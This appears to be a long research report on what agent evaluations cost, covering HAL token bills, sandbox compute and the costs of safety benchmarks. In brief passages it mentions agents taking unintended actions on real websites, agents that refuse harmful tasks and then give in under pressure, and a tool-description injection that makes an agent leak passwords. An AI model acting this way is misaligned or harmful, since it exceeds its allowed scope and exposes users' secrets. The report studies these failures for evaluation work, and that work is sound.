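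The token total does not fit the dollar total. Kapoor and colleagues report a little over 2.5 billion tokens in their logs. At a total cost of $40,000, that averages about $16 per million tokens, which is more than the input price of Opus 4.1, even though two-thirds of the money went to other models.

One GPT-5 run on GAIA cost $360, of which $149 paid for 14.9 million output tokens. The remaining $211 would pay for about 168 million input tokens. The run would then account for 7% of the 2.5 billion tokens but only 1% of the total cost. The 2.5 billion probably leaves out many of the tokens that the harness priced, so the counts for individual runs are a better starting point for recalculating HAL's costs at new prices.

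Technical failures can also distort the scores reported beside the costs. Providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and running hundreds of rollouts at once quickly reaches those limits. If a scaffold neither retries a rejected request nor reports the error, the harness marks the rollout as a wrong answer, and the score understates what the model can do.

The team lost the $1,000 it spent on TAU-bench Airline because it discarded all the scores. The benchmark's official scaffold shows the model a few worked examples before each task, and the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after running the scaffold with several models, when they used a language model to search the transcripts.

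The paper's examples of unsafe actions still come from the discarded runs. In one, Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Leaked answers invalidate an accuracy score, but the transcripts are still evidence of what the agent can do.

### The Open Agent Leaderboard

*The Open Agent Leaderboard* (2026) takes the comparison of scaffolds further, with newer models. It covers five scaffolds, five models and six benchmarks in coding, customer service, technical support, personal assistance and research. Its software, Exgentic, gives every benchmark the same format (a task, its context and the permitted actions), so that each scaffold can attempt all six without adjustments for any one of them. Costs are per task, whereas HAL's are per run. These were the top five agents when the developers introduced the leaderboard:

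| Scaffold | Model | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 |
| ReAct with shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 |
| ReAct with shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 |

Shortlisting means giving the model only the tools that look relevant to the task. It improved results with every model tested.

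The first agent in the table costs 13 times as much per task as the fourth and succeeds 11 percentage points more often. Under the stricter frontier rule, which counts mixtures of agents, only these two remain on the frontier. Sending about half the tasks to each would cost roughly as much as using Smolagent for all of them and would succeed slightly more often.

Hugging Face reports that the Exgentic team spent $22,000 on its comparison and found a 33-fold difference in cost between agents attempting the same tasks. The leaderboard's launch post gives neither figure. Hugging Face attributes the spread to the scaffold, but among the top five agents, the model seems to matter at least as much. With Opus 4.5, the most expensive of the four scaffolds cost 2.3 times as much as the cheapest. With the ReAct scaffold, Opus 4.5 cost 5.7 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro and had the same success rate.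 Five top-ranked agents are a small, selected sample, but the 33-fold gap across all the combinations probably reflects both the scaffold and the model.

The developers also found that failed rollouts cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones, because some agents work for a long time before giving up. Two agents whose successful rollouts cost the same can therefore have different total costs if one fails more often.

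General-purpose agents were usually less accurate than specialized ones in HAL, but on most of the Open Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks, the best of them matched or beat specialized systems. The comparisons differ, however. HAL tested one simple general scaffold with the same models as the specialized scaffolds, whereas the Open Agent Leaderboard compared its best general agent on each benchmark with the top entry on that benchmark's own leaderboard, which may use a different model. Specialized scaffolds may also help less with better models.

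### What repetition costs

Kapoor and colleagues ran most configurations only once because they could not afford more. A single run of 50 tasks gives an imprecise score. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of:

**√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points**

On SWE-bench Verified Mini, equally good agents could score 54%, 50% and 46%. Averaging eight runs divides the standard deviation by the square root of eight, reducing it to 2.5 points. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many runs.

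Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of everything in HAL would cost about $320,000, eight times the original project's $40,000. Most of the extra money would go to a few expensive agents. Eight passes through eight benchmarks would cost about $376 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and about $40,000 with Opus 4.1, as much as the whole original project.

Repeated runs can also show how consistent an agent is. Hugging Face cites the original TAU-bench research, in which an agent's success rate was 60% on a single attempt but only 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on fewer than 2% of them, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. Anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with payments or private data needs to know which tasks it does reliably, and a single run can't show that.

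More runs give a more precise score on the same 50 tasks, but another 50 tasks might still give a different result. More runs also repeat any mistake in the setup. Eight runs with the leaking TAU-bench scaffold would have wasted about $8,000, so it makes sense to inspect the transcripts of one run before paying for seven more.

Not every agent needs eight runs. An evaluator could rerun only the agents whose scores are too close to rank, or use a stopping rule such as AISI's.

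### Running fewer tasks

The other way to save money is to leave out tasks that do little to help rank agents, such as those that every agent solves or none does. Franck Ndzomga, one of HAL's coauthors, tested a filter that keeps only tasks that agents solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. According to Hugging Face, this made evaluations 2 to 3.5 times cheaper and largely preserved the ranking, even for new scaffolds and later models.

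Hugging Face also cites Ndzomga's total of $46,000 across 242 runs and calls it an independent reproduction of HAL's costs. But Ndzomga helped build HAL, so the total is better understood as a second count from inside the project, probably made after the leaderboard had grown. The average of $190 per run is close to the $199 in the paper's tables.

Chat suites allow much larger savings. Perlitz and colleagues found in 2023 that HELM could rank models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computation. According to Hugging Face, another team cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

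Several differences explain why agent benchmarks can't shrink as far:

- Chat suites start with thousands of questions, many of which measure nearly the same thing. HAL's benchmarks have between 33 and 307 tasks. Cutting a 50-task benchmark by a factor of 100 would leave half a task.
- An agent's result on one task varies more between attempts, because an early mistake can change everything that follows. The remaining tasks need more repetition to make up for this.
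- Each remaining task is still a long rollout with many model calls.

If the same savings applied to repeated runs, the filter would cut the cost of eight runs from $320,000 to between $91,000 and $160,000. That is still at least twice what HAL spent on single runs. The filter also depends on earlier results, so somebody must first pay to run the full benchmark with a range of agents.

Filtering is riskier in a safety test. A task on which agents behave safely 97% of the time would fall outside the 30% to 70% band, but it may be the only task that reveals a rare but serious failure. The filter also changes the agents' scores, even though it preserves their order, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often the model causes harm, not just how it ranks. An evaluator could compare models on the filtered set and estimate the rate of harm on the full set.

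### Where HAL stands now

The leaderboard had grown to 26,597 rollouts by April 2026. The front page of Princeton University's *HAL* site still showed that number in November 2026, with a notice that the team had stopped adding new models to focus on reliability. The newest models among its top results are Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some entries have changed since the paper. Opus 4.1 with SWE-Agent now scores 68% on SWE-bench Verified Mini at a cost of $1,351, compared with 54% and $1,790 in the paper. Anyone who cites a HAL figure should give its date.

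The later entries also show how quickly a better model and scaffold can reduce the cost of a result. On CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code scaffold scored 77.8% for $87, compared with the paper's best result of 51.1% for $412. After correcting grading errors by hand, the team raised that 77.8% score to 95.5% and declared the benchmark solved.

The front page lists the same nine benchmarks as the paper. None is a safety benchmark, although the site has a separate page for AgentHarm. The team considered 30 benchmarks when designing HAL, including MobileSafetyBench and two tests of hacking ability. They put off adding a cybersecurity benchmark because it was hard to connect to the harness.

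Princeton University also offers a reliability dashboard that rates agents on consistency, predictability, robustness, safety and self-awareness. It follows a paper in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues propose 12 measures of reliability. Hugging Face reports that they found recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

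## How much of the bill is the sandbox

HAL's published costs leave out all or nearly all of the cost of its virtual machines. This matters little when a run uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, but it matters more with a cheap model, because an hour in a sandbox costs the same for any model. In one comparison from late 2026, machines made up 16% of the bill for one model and 74% for another.

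### What a sandbox reserves

A sandbox sets aside processors, memory and disk space on a host machine, usually with a network connection. Cloud companies sell processors as vCPUs, each typically half a physical core. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices of Daytona, which rents out sandboxes, as $0.0504 an hour per vCPU and $0.0162 an hour per GiB of memory. A sandbox with 2 vCPUs and 8 GiB therefore costs $0.23 an hour, and more than half of that is for memory.

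The sandbox charge continues while the model generates its next response. The agent's files and running programs must still be there when the next tool call arrives, so the provider can't clear the space and rent it to someone else. The processors are mostly idle in the meantime, but the memory stays occupied.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured CPU and memory use in 144 rollouts of Claude Code, a coding agent, fixing software bugs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent used 13% of one core on average. Memory use stayed near 185 MB for long periods, then jumped for a second or two when a tool call ran tests or installed packages. In the most extreme rollout, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. A 1 GB sandbox would have been large enough nearly all the time but would have crashed at the peak, so the evaluator has to pay for about 4 GB throughout.

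### Pricing one rollout

The machine cost of a rollout is:

**sandbox cost = hourly rate × (start-up + model time + tool time + scoring)**

Suppose a sandbox costs $0.23 an hour and a rollout takes 30 minutes, with 20% of that time spent in tool calls, the average Zheng and colleagues measured for Haiku (excluding start-up). The tools run for 6 minutes, and the sandbox is idle for the other 24 while the model responds. The sandbox costs 11.5 cents for the rollout, including 9.2 cents for idle time, so each hour of tool execution effectively costs $1.15.

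Doubling the model's reply speed would cut the rollout to 18 minutes and the machine cost to 6.9 cents, while doubling the speed of the tools would only cut the machine cost to 10.4 cents.

Start-up matters most in short rollouts. Three minutes of start-up would add 10% to the machine cost of the 30-minute rollout, but 60% to that of a five-minute one. Zheng and colleagues found that start-up took 31% to 48% of total time, not counting the time to download container images, which averaged 3.5 GB.

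The sandbox's share of the bill depends on how much the rollout spends on tokens. The sandbox is 10% of the total if the rollout uses $1 of tokens, and 70% if it uses 5 cents.

### The share in published tests

*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the sandbox's share of the bill on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. The study ran three OpenAI models at maximum reasoning effort and left out tasks that need graphics processors. Terminal-Bench tests capability, and comparable figures for safety tests are scarce. The last three rows of the table below are estimates from published token costs and running times.

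| Test and model | Sandbox cost per $1 of tokens | Sandbox share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Sol | $0.20 | 16.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.50 | 33.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Luna | $2.88 | 74.2% |
| ReproBench, five models | $0.06 | 5.9% |
| MobileCybench, GPT-5.5 | $0.01 | 1.2% |
| MobileCybench, GLM-5.2 | $0.05 | 4.7% |

The gap in sandbox share between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna comes mostly from token prices, since Luna's tokens cost a twentieth as much. If both models had used the same number of tokens and the same machine time, the sandbox would have made up about 80% of Luna's bill, close to the measured 74.2%.

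The cost of the sandbox also limits how much a cheaper model can save. Switching from GPT-6 Sol to Luna would cut token spending by 93% but total spending by only 78%, assuming the sandbox costs the same for both.

Li and colleagues expect the sandbox's share of the bill to keep growing. They compared the October 2026 prices of models that score at least 50% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. The cheapest of those released in November 2025 costs $4.50 per million tokens, and the cheapest released in July 2026 costs $0.11, a 40-fold difference. Amazon's rates for running containers, meanwhile, barely changed over the past year.

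The newer model, Ling 3.0 Flash, scores lower than the older one, Gemini 3 Pro (50.2% against 73.9%). But GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, scores 84.3% and costs $0.12, so the price of a given level of ability has fallen. Sandbox companies, meanwhile, have held their prices. *Arctic-SWE*, a paper on training coding agents, reports that Daytona and its competitor E2B charged the same rates in September 2026 as Peng and colleagues had recorded in April.

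At $0.23 an hour, the 88.9 hours of running time that He and colleagues report for ReproBench cost an estimated $20, compared with $329 for tokens. The sandbox is therefore about 6% of the bill, or about 3% if only the paid models are counted. Containers cost even less in the study of 4,047 short sessions, which took 16.7 container-hours.

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find security flaws in 13 Android apps. In the tests where the agent received only the packaged app and had to write a malicious app to attack it, GPT-5.5 averaged $22.86 and 37 minutes per rollout, and GLM-5.2 averaged $7.99 and 52 minutes. Assuming a machine with 4 vCPUs and 16 GiB of memory at $0.46 an hour, the sandbox would account for about 1% of the bill for GPT-5.5 and 5% for GLM-5.2. A larger machine would raise these shares, but even at four times the hourly rate they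 would stay below 20%.

The sandbox's share of the bill is low in these safety tests partly because the models are expensive. GPT-5.5's input tokens cost 50 times as much as GPT-6 Luna's. If Luna used the same number of tokens and took as long, the sandbox would be about 38% of the MobileCybench bill.

Safety tests also vary widely in the machines they need. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks reserve between 2 and 16 processors. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which measures how often coding agents succeed at harmful tasks, gives each container one processor, 0.5 GB of memory and at most ten minutes. At Daytona's rates, that costs at most a cent per rollout. A test with mocked tools needs no sandbox. A judge that reads long transcripts adds to the token bill, which lowers the sandbox's share of the total.

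Phone emulators, full virtual machines and slow tools raise the sandbox's share of the bill. Refusals lower the total bill but also raise the sandbox's share, because the model uses few tokens after the evaluator has already paid to start the environment.

### Renting sandboxes or running them

Peng and colleagues built Orchard, a system for running sandboxes on an ordinary cloud account, and compared its cost with that of managed services. Their example is 128 sandboxes with 2 vCPUs and 8 GiB each, running for 240 hours, or 30,720 sandbox-hours. It represents a training job, but an evaluator would pay the same rates.

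| Option | Published cost | Recomputed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modal | $10,305 | $10,305 |
| Daytona or E2B | $7,078 | $7,078 |
| Self-run, full price | $3,362 | $3,362 |
| Self-run, discounted machines | $673 | $831 |

The self-run options use 17 machines, 16 for sandboxes and one for the software that manages them. The discounted machines cost $0.165 an hour instead of $0.824 because the cloud company can take them back at short notice. The published $673 applies the discount to all 17, but Peng and colleagues state that the managing machine is billed at full price. Correcting this gives $634 for the sandbox machines and $198 for the managing machine. This lowers the saving over Daytona from the published 90% to 88%.

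In the example, eight sandboxes also reserve all 16 vCPUs and 64 GiB on each machine, leaving nothing for the host's own software. If only seven fit, the job needs three more machines, and the totals rise to about $3,955 at full price and $950 with the discount.

Self-run machines cost money even when idle. At full price, Orchard is cheaper than Daytona only if its sandboxes are busy more than 47% of the time. An evaluator who runs a few hundred rollouts once a month may spend less with a service that bills by the second, especially since the self-run totals exclude staff time for maintenance.

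Discounted machines are also riskier for evaluation than for many other jobs, because if the provider takes a machine back mid-rollout, the tokens already used are wasted. The discount saves about 8 cents per sandbox-hour, based on the corrected total. Suppose a one-hour rollout uses $10 of tokens and an interruption wastes half of them on average. The discount then loses money if more than about one rollout in 60 is interrupted.

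For a managed sandbox with 4 vCPUs and 16 GiB, *Arctic-SWE* (2026) lists hourly rates from $0.20 at Northflank and Morph to $0.84 at Runloop. It puts self-run hosts at just under $0.10 per sandbox per hour. That figure implies 252 sandboxes on eight hosts with 256 vCPUs in total, or about one vCPU and 4 GiB per sandbox. If each sandbox reserved 4 vCPUs and 16 GiB, only 64 would fit and each would cost $0.38 an hour, nearly twice the cheapest managed rate. The saving therefore depends on putting more sandboxes on each machine than it could serve if all of them were busy at once.

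### Sharing a machine without changing the result

Packing sandboxes together saves money because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a host that reserved each sandbox's full allocation used an average of 23% of its processor capacity over six hours. But if several agents start heavy tool calls at once, they compete for processors and memory, and every call slows down.

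Li and colleagues designed TideSand to share machines while avoiding these collisions. It works at the level of the tool call:

1. Software between the agent and the model holds back any reply that contains a potentially heavy tool call.
2. A scheduler predicts how much processor time the call will need from that sandbox's last three heavy calls. It releases the reply when there is room on the host.
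3. When memory runs short, TideSand moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and restores it before their next tool call.
4. If the host still becomes overloaded, TideSand stops some of the calls, returns their sandboxes to a saved state and tries again later.

The wait looks to the agent like a slow model reply, and the tool call then runs at close to normal speed.

Across six combinations of model and benchmark, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per host-hour as full reservation. If machine costs fell by the same factor, the sandbox's share of the bill for GPT-6 Luna would drop from 74% to between 22% and 43%. Li and colleagues also measured fidelity, the share of tool calls lasting at least a second that took no more than 10% longer than on an uncontended machine. TideSand's fidelity was 7% to 44% higher than that of simpler sharing methods with similar output.

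Slow tool calls can change scores directly. AlgoTune asks agents to make programs run faster and scores them by measured running time. Li and colleagues scored the same finished programs under different sharing methods, so any errors in the scores came from the sharing method alone. A method that admitted new sandboxes whenever the host seemed to have enough free capacity changed the scores by an average of +77%, with a standard deviation of 278%. With TideSand, the average change was −4% and the standard deviation was 14%. When they repeated the test with full reservation, the average change was +1% and the standard deviation was 5%.

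AlgoTune is unusually sensitive to sharing a host because it measures speed. Sharing a host distorted timings least on Terminal-Bench, whose tool calls are shorter. Most safety tests don't score speed, but many use time limits. *VeriHarm-Bench* stops a shell command after 60 seconds, so a command that normally takes 40 seconds could fail on a busy host.

If a safety test using TideSand has an overall time limit, the harness should stop the clock while TideSand holds a reply. TideSand also undoes some tool calls, which is harder to accommodate. If an agent emails a password to a mail server outside its sandbox, returning the sandbox to an earlier state doesn't remove the message from the server, and the retry may send it again. The harness might then count one leak as two. TideSand undid fewer than 0.5% of calls in the experiments, but an evaluator studying rare harms could turn the undo feature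 off.

Rented sandboxes may have the same problem. Li and colleagues report that E2B allocates physical memory only when a sandbox uses it, and that Modal lets sandboxes use more processors than they reserved when others are idle. A rented sandbox may therefore run faster at quiet times.

### How the size of the sandbox changes scores

Reserving less memory also saves money, but it can cause failures that have little to do with the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested this by running the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for its task, and the loosest set no limit.

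Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest resource limits to 0.5% under the loosest, and the score rose by 6 percentage points. Raising resources to three times the recommended level cut errors to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed rollouts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, partly because more memory let agents use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

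On one of the statistics tasks, some models first install a standard set of data-analysis tools and run out of memory under a tight limit, while others code the mathematics themselves and succeed. A tight memory limit therefore favors models whose usual approach happens to use less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where raising memory to five times the baseline improved the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

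Anthropic recommends publishing both the resources guaranteed to each container and the limit at which the system stops the container. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, setting the limit at three times the guaranteed amount removed most crashes without noticeably raising the score. Anthropic also advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators document and match their settings.

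Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0. It also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, so that strong models rarely run out of time. An agent that got stuck for the full eight hours on a machine costing $0.46 an hour would add $3.69 to the bill. The maintainers treat any change in the agent's resources as a reason to rerun the benchmark, so evaluators can't mix old and new scores.

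A small sandbox can make an agent look safer, just as a tight budget cap can. Evaluators should therefore count crashed rollouts separately from safe outcomes.

### What safety tests add

A safety test needs a fresh environment for every rollout, since a file or message left over from one attack could affect the next. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 212 risky coding tasks its own container and pairs each task with a harmless version, to distinguish agents that avoid harm from agents that can't do the work. The evaluation covered 51 combinations of model and scaffold and took 86,496 rollouts, or four attempts by each combination at each version of a task. One minute of start-up per rollout would add 1,442 hours, or about $330 at $0.23 an hour.

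The environment also has to record harm that the transcript may not show. In one example from Feng and colleagues, an agent installs a malicious package that secretly sends out passwords. The transcript shows only an ordinary installation, so a local server stands in for the attacker's and records whether the passwords arrive.

Some tests need more than one environment per rollout. For its computer-use tests, *cua-speedrun* (2026) runs the agent and the desktop it controls in separate sandboxes. This keeps setup and scoring independent of the agent, but the evaluator pays for both sandboxes. MobileCybench gives the agent a container, an Android emulator and the app's supporting services, then replays the finished attack on a clean emulator to check whether it works.

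Extra services don't always need much hardware. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) tests agents on simulated computer networks of up to 23 containers, and each network fits in 2 to 3 GB of memory. The model provider's quota, not the machines, limited how many rollouts could run at once.

Isolating agents also adds to the cost. Containers share the host's operating system kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw may escape and reach other rollouts on the same machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel and separates agents better, but it takes longer to start and needs memory for a second operating system, so fewer sandboxes may fit on one host.

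*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, the study behind the 4,047 sessions, shows why containment and record-keeping need separate checks. In a test with three sessions running at a time, none of 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong session's log. But the study doesn't rely on the containers to prevent harm. It uses fake passwords, and the attacks send them to addresses that don't belong to anyone.

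Blocking the network takes little work. Orchard stops sandboxes from opening outside connections by default and allows them only where a task needs them. Replacing the websites an agent would otherwise visit takes far more work, as the long list of bugs in ClawsBench's imitation services showed. Evaluators have good reason to do that work. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

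### What papers leave out

Zhang and colleagues report the tokens, API cost and duration of the MobileCybench rollouts in detail, but they neither fix nor report the host's processors, memory and disk. Their costs, like those in *Beyond Success Rate*, also exclude the host. Going by the estimates above, the host probably added few dollars. The missing specifications could matter more, because each agent had two hours to find and exploit a flaw. In 6 of Claude Opus 4.8's 50 combinations of app and test setting, its two attempts averaged more than two hours. A faster emulator might have let it try more attacks in that time, but readers can't tell how fast the emulator was.

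*DIBench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate phones, reports the local hardware but no running times or total compute cost. It explains that these times depend on delays at the model provider and in the phone interface, which the researchers couldn't control. Evaluators still pay for those delays, so even an approximate total, or the range across several runs, would help someone plan a replication.

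A short compute record can be enough to estimate what the sandbox cost. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), which reran the tests on code that agents had already written, reports the container-hours for each stage, which total 345. It also gives each container's allocation (four logical processors and 8 GiB of memory) and the maximum number running at once (24). At Daytona's rates, repeating all the stages would cost about $114.

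## What safety benchmarks have cost and what cost adds to a safety score

Published costs for agentic safety tests range from 11 cents for a single run to about $44,000 for a whole study. Prices and the number of tasks explain much of that range, as they do for capability tests. But in a safety test, the behavior being tested also affects the cost, because an agent that immediately refuses a harmful request uses very few tokens.

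### How refusals change the bill

HAL's page for AgentHarm, *AgentHarm Benchmark*, covers six long-outdated models from 2024 and lists separate costs for the harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts. A run through the harmful tasks cost between $0.11 and $17.42, and a run through the harmless ones cost between $0.14 and $70.10.

The two sets appear to be the same size, so readers can compare the two bills directly. The page doesn't give the number of tasks, but every refusal rate on it works out to a whole number of tasks out of 176. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of 88.07% is 155 refusals.

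| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Refused harmless tasks | Cost, harmful | Cost, harmless | Cost ratio | Ratio if refusals were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1% | 7.4% | $1.72 | $6.59 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.1% | 13.1% | $1.03 | $2.46 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| o1 | 75.6% | 4.0% | $17.42 | $70.10 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| o1-mini | 72.2% | 5.1% | $2.30 | $7.82 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
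| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 0.0% | $1.39 | $2.27 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.5% | 0.0% | $0.11 | $0.14 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The cost ratio is the harmless bill divided by the harmful one. The last column predicts that ratio on the assumption that a refusal costs nothing and every other rollout costs the same in both sets:

**predicted ratio = (1 − refusal rate on harmless tasks) / (1 − refusal rate on harmful tasks)**

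The prediction is close for the four OpenAI models, so refusals alone could explain most of the difference between their two bills. It is too high for the other two models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the numbers would match if a refusal cost about 14% of a full rollout. This is plausible because the harness must send the instructions and tool descriptions before the model can refuse, and some models make a few tool calls before refusing.

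Another possible reason for Llama's low ratio is that many of its harmless rollouts ended early in failure. It scored only 27% on the harmless tasks, compared with 60% or more for the other five models. Failing at tasks also improves Llama's safety score. It has the lowest harm score of the six (7.5%, compared with 11.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), although it refused less often than Claude. When it didn't refuse, its harm score was 38%, compared with 92% for Claude.

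A crash also ends a rollout early, so a low bill may mean that the agent behaved well, that it couldn't do the task, or that something broke. An evaluator can't tell which from the total alone, but a low total is a reason to check the transcripts.

Plotting cost against either score alone would also mislead a buyer choosing among these six models. On the harmful tasks, only two models are on the frontier of low harm and low cost: GPT-4o mini, which is very cheap but did the most harm, and Llama, which performs tasks poorly. On the harmless tasks, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, the two models that refused least, make up the frontier of high accuracy and low cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is on neither frontier, although it had a harm score of 11.6% and 75% accuracy on the harmless tasks.

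The cost of running a model on harmful tasks is a poor predictor of its cost in ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only 24% more than GPT-4o on the harmful tasks but 2.9 times as much on the harmless ones.

Refusals also make newer models cheaper to test. In the hacking test that Kassianik and colleagues ran in 2026, Claude Fable 5's 117 refusals cost $1.64, or 1.4 cents per attempt. Models that attempted most of the hacking tasks cost between $37 and $95 per run. On the defensive tasks, where Claude Fable 5 refused only 5 of 93 attempts, it cost 34 cents per attempt. Refusals were especially cheap because the harness stopped each attempt at the first refusal it detected.

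A test of an agent's conduct that stops at the first refusal can miss unsafe behavior, because some agents refuse and then give in. Asif and colleagues kept pressing agents that had refused. Of the rollouts that began with a refusal, 47% ended in an unsafe completion for Claude Haiku 4.5, 60% for Mistral Large 3, and 8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Stopping at the first refusal would have saved tokens but recorded all of these rollouts as safe.

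A failed rollout can cost more than a successful one. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a capability test of long command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per failed task and $101 per solved task. It kept working on the hard tasks. A weak agent may therefore cost little if it gives up or a lot if it persists.

In prompt injection tests, a safe agent still finishes the user's task, so behaving safely doesn't shorten the rollout. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that an AgentDojo case on GPT-4o cost 5.6 cents with an attack and 4.1 cents without one. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) extended AgentDojo's banking tasks and estimated $8 for 192 cases with an attack and $2 for 48 without, or 4.2 cents per case in both conditions. Refusals explain a low cost mainly when the user's whole request is harmful.

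### Paying to show that the agent could do the task

Llama's result on AgentHarm shows why a safety test needs evidence that the agent could have done the task. V³AST-Bench, the coding test by Feng and colleagues, provides that evidence with harmless versions of its 212 risky tasks.

In one pair, the agent must look up how many errors a service recorded in the past week. In the risky version, the lookup tool's description tells the agent to attach all its environment variables, which include passwords. In the harmless version, the user asks the agent to attach a file of public sample settings. An agent that leaks nothing in the risky version may have recognized the trap or may simply have failed to use the tool. If it can send the sample file in the harmless version, failure to use the tool is a less likely explanation.

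A task counts toward the safety score only if the agent completes the harmless version in all four attempts, and it counts as unsafe if the agent does harm in any of the four risky attempts. With the Claude Code scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the harmless check on 195 of the 212 tasks and did harm on about 21% of those. With the same scaffold, the small model Qwen3.5-4B passed the check on only 110 tasks, so on the other 102, harmless behavior would have been weak evidence of safety.

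The check doubles the number of rollouts and containers to start. One combination of model and scaffold needs 212 × 2 × 4 = 1,696 rollouts, half of them harmless.

Feng and colleagues set a dollar cap for only one of the five scaffolds, Mini-SWE-agent. It allows $1.50 and 40 model calls per rollout, with 60 calls for some longer tasks. At that cap, the most that one model could cost is:

**1,696 × $1.50 = $2,544**

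The harmless versions account for $1,272 of this. Running all eleven models with this scaffold could cost about $28,000. The maximum is somewhat higher, because tasks with several user messages are allowed $1.50 per message, and the harness reruns attempts that time out or hit provider errors. The other four scaffolds have a limit of 15 minutes per user message but no stated spending cap.

Actual spending was probably far below the ceiling. Feng and colleagues publish no dollar total, but they report more than 9 billion tokens for all 86,496 rollouts, or about 104,000 per rollout. At an average of $1 per million tokens after cache discounts, the study would have cost about $9,000, or $176 per combination, which is 7% of the ceiling for Mini-SWE-agent. The assumed price could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and the researchers ran three of the models on their own GPUs. The recorded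 running time of 4,763 hours would add about $1,100 at the $0.23 per sandbox-hour used earlier. The researchers may have the data to calculate the real figure, because a proxy recorded every model request and response.

An evaluator could save some of this money by running the harmless versions first. Once an agent fails one of them, the task can no longer count toward its safety score, so the evaluator can skip the four risky attempts. With Claude Code, this would remove 24% of Qwen3.5-4B's rollouts but only 4% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The saving is smallest for strong models, which usually have the highest prices.

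Cutting the repetitions would save more but would make agents look safer. Across all combinations, agents did harm on 46.0% of eligible tasks when judged on one attempt, and on 51.0%, 53.4% and 55.0% with two, three and four attempts. A single attempt would miss the largest share of failures for some of the safer models. Qwen3.8-Max did harm on 16.6% of tasks in one attempt and 25.0% in four, so a single attempt would have missed a third of its known failures.

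Using one scaffold instead of five would cut the 51 combinations to 11, but it would also hide large differences between scaffolds. GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of eligible tasks with Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% with Codex, although it passed the harmless check equally often with both. Someone who tested only the cheaper scaffold could badly misjudge the model's safety with the other.

### Other published bills

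*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) estimates that running nine models, each with two scaffolds, once on each of 353 tasks would cost about $5,000, including a margin for unexpected costs. This comes to about 79 cents for each of the 6,354 rollouts. The agents have to find and repair security flaws, so the test measures a defensive skill, not whether an agent behaves safely.

Language models also wrote SecProbe's tasks, at about $0.64 per task for model use. That figure excludes the cost of having experts review a sample of the tasks. Running one task on all 18 combinations costs about $14, more than 20 times as much as writing it.

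Luo and colleagues reduce the larger cost by choosing each agent's next task based on its earlier results. For models not used to build the test, this method needed 140 tasks to estimate ability to a set precision, compared with 181 chosen at random. At 79 cents each, 140 tasks cost about $110 per combination, compared with $278 for the full set. In a test of conduct, this method could skip the tasks that reveal rare failures, as could the task filter tried on HAL.

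Several other recent studies publish bills for safety tests or closely related ones:

- *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports between 1.8 and 7.6 cents per rollout for the models it reached through paid interfaces. GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, cost about twice as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5.
- *ORBIT* (2026), which tests groups of agents, reports about $7,680 in model fees and $294 for virtual machines. One 50-rollout coding test cost $40.76, including $1.27 for machines.
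- *CLASHarness* (2026) studies conflict among computer-use agents. Testing ten models in 600 rounds each cost $11,737. Adding GPT-6 Astra, with a limit of 40 steps instead of 20, raised the total to $14,740.
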